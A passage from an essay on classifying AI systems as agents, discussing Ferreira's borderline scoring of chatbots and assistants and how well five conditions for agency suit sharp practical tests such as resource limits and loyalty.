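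A sharp line between agents and other systems can also depend on a very small judgement. Ferreira classifies a chatbot without memory as a delegated system, and a chat assistant with memory and tools as a delegated agent. The two differ in a single score, for how the system weighs the significance of a situation, which is "absent" for the chatbot and "partial" for the assistant. Ferreira recommends marking such scores as critical and reporting the alternative classification where that is useful. This is good practice, but by recommending it Ferreira concedes much of what Russell and Norvig say.

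The reply therefore justifies sharp tests for particular acts and purposes, and some of the five conditions suit such tests better than others. Condition 4 works well for accounts and payments. *Overlaying Governance* observes that it is easier to limit which resources an agent can reach than everything it might do. Condition 3 needs repeated trials and some agreement on how large a difference in scores counts. Condition 5 has no definite answer where Ana's preferences have gaps. Courts do decide whether a human agent was loyal, but only after hearing what the agent knew and what the client had said. An airline's server has no time for this because it must decide within seconds whether to sell the seat.
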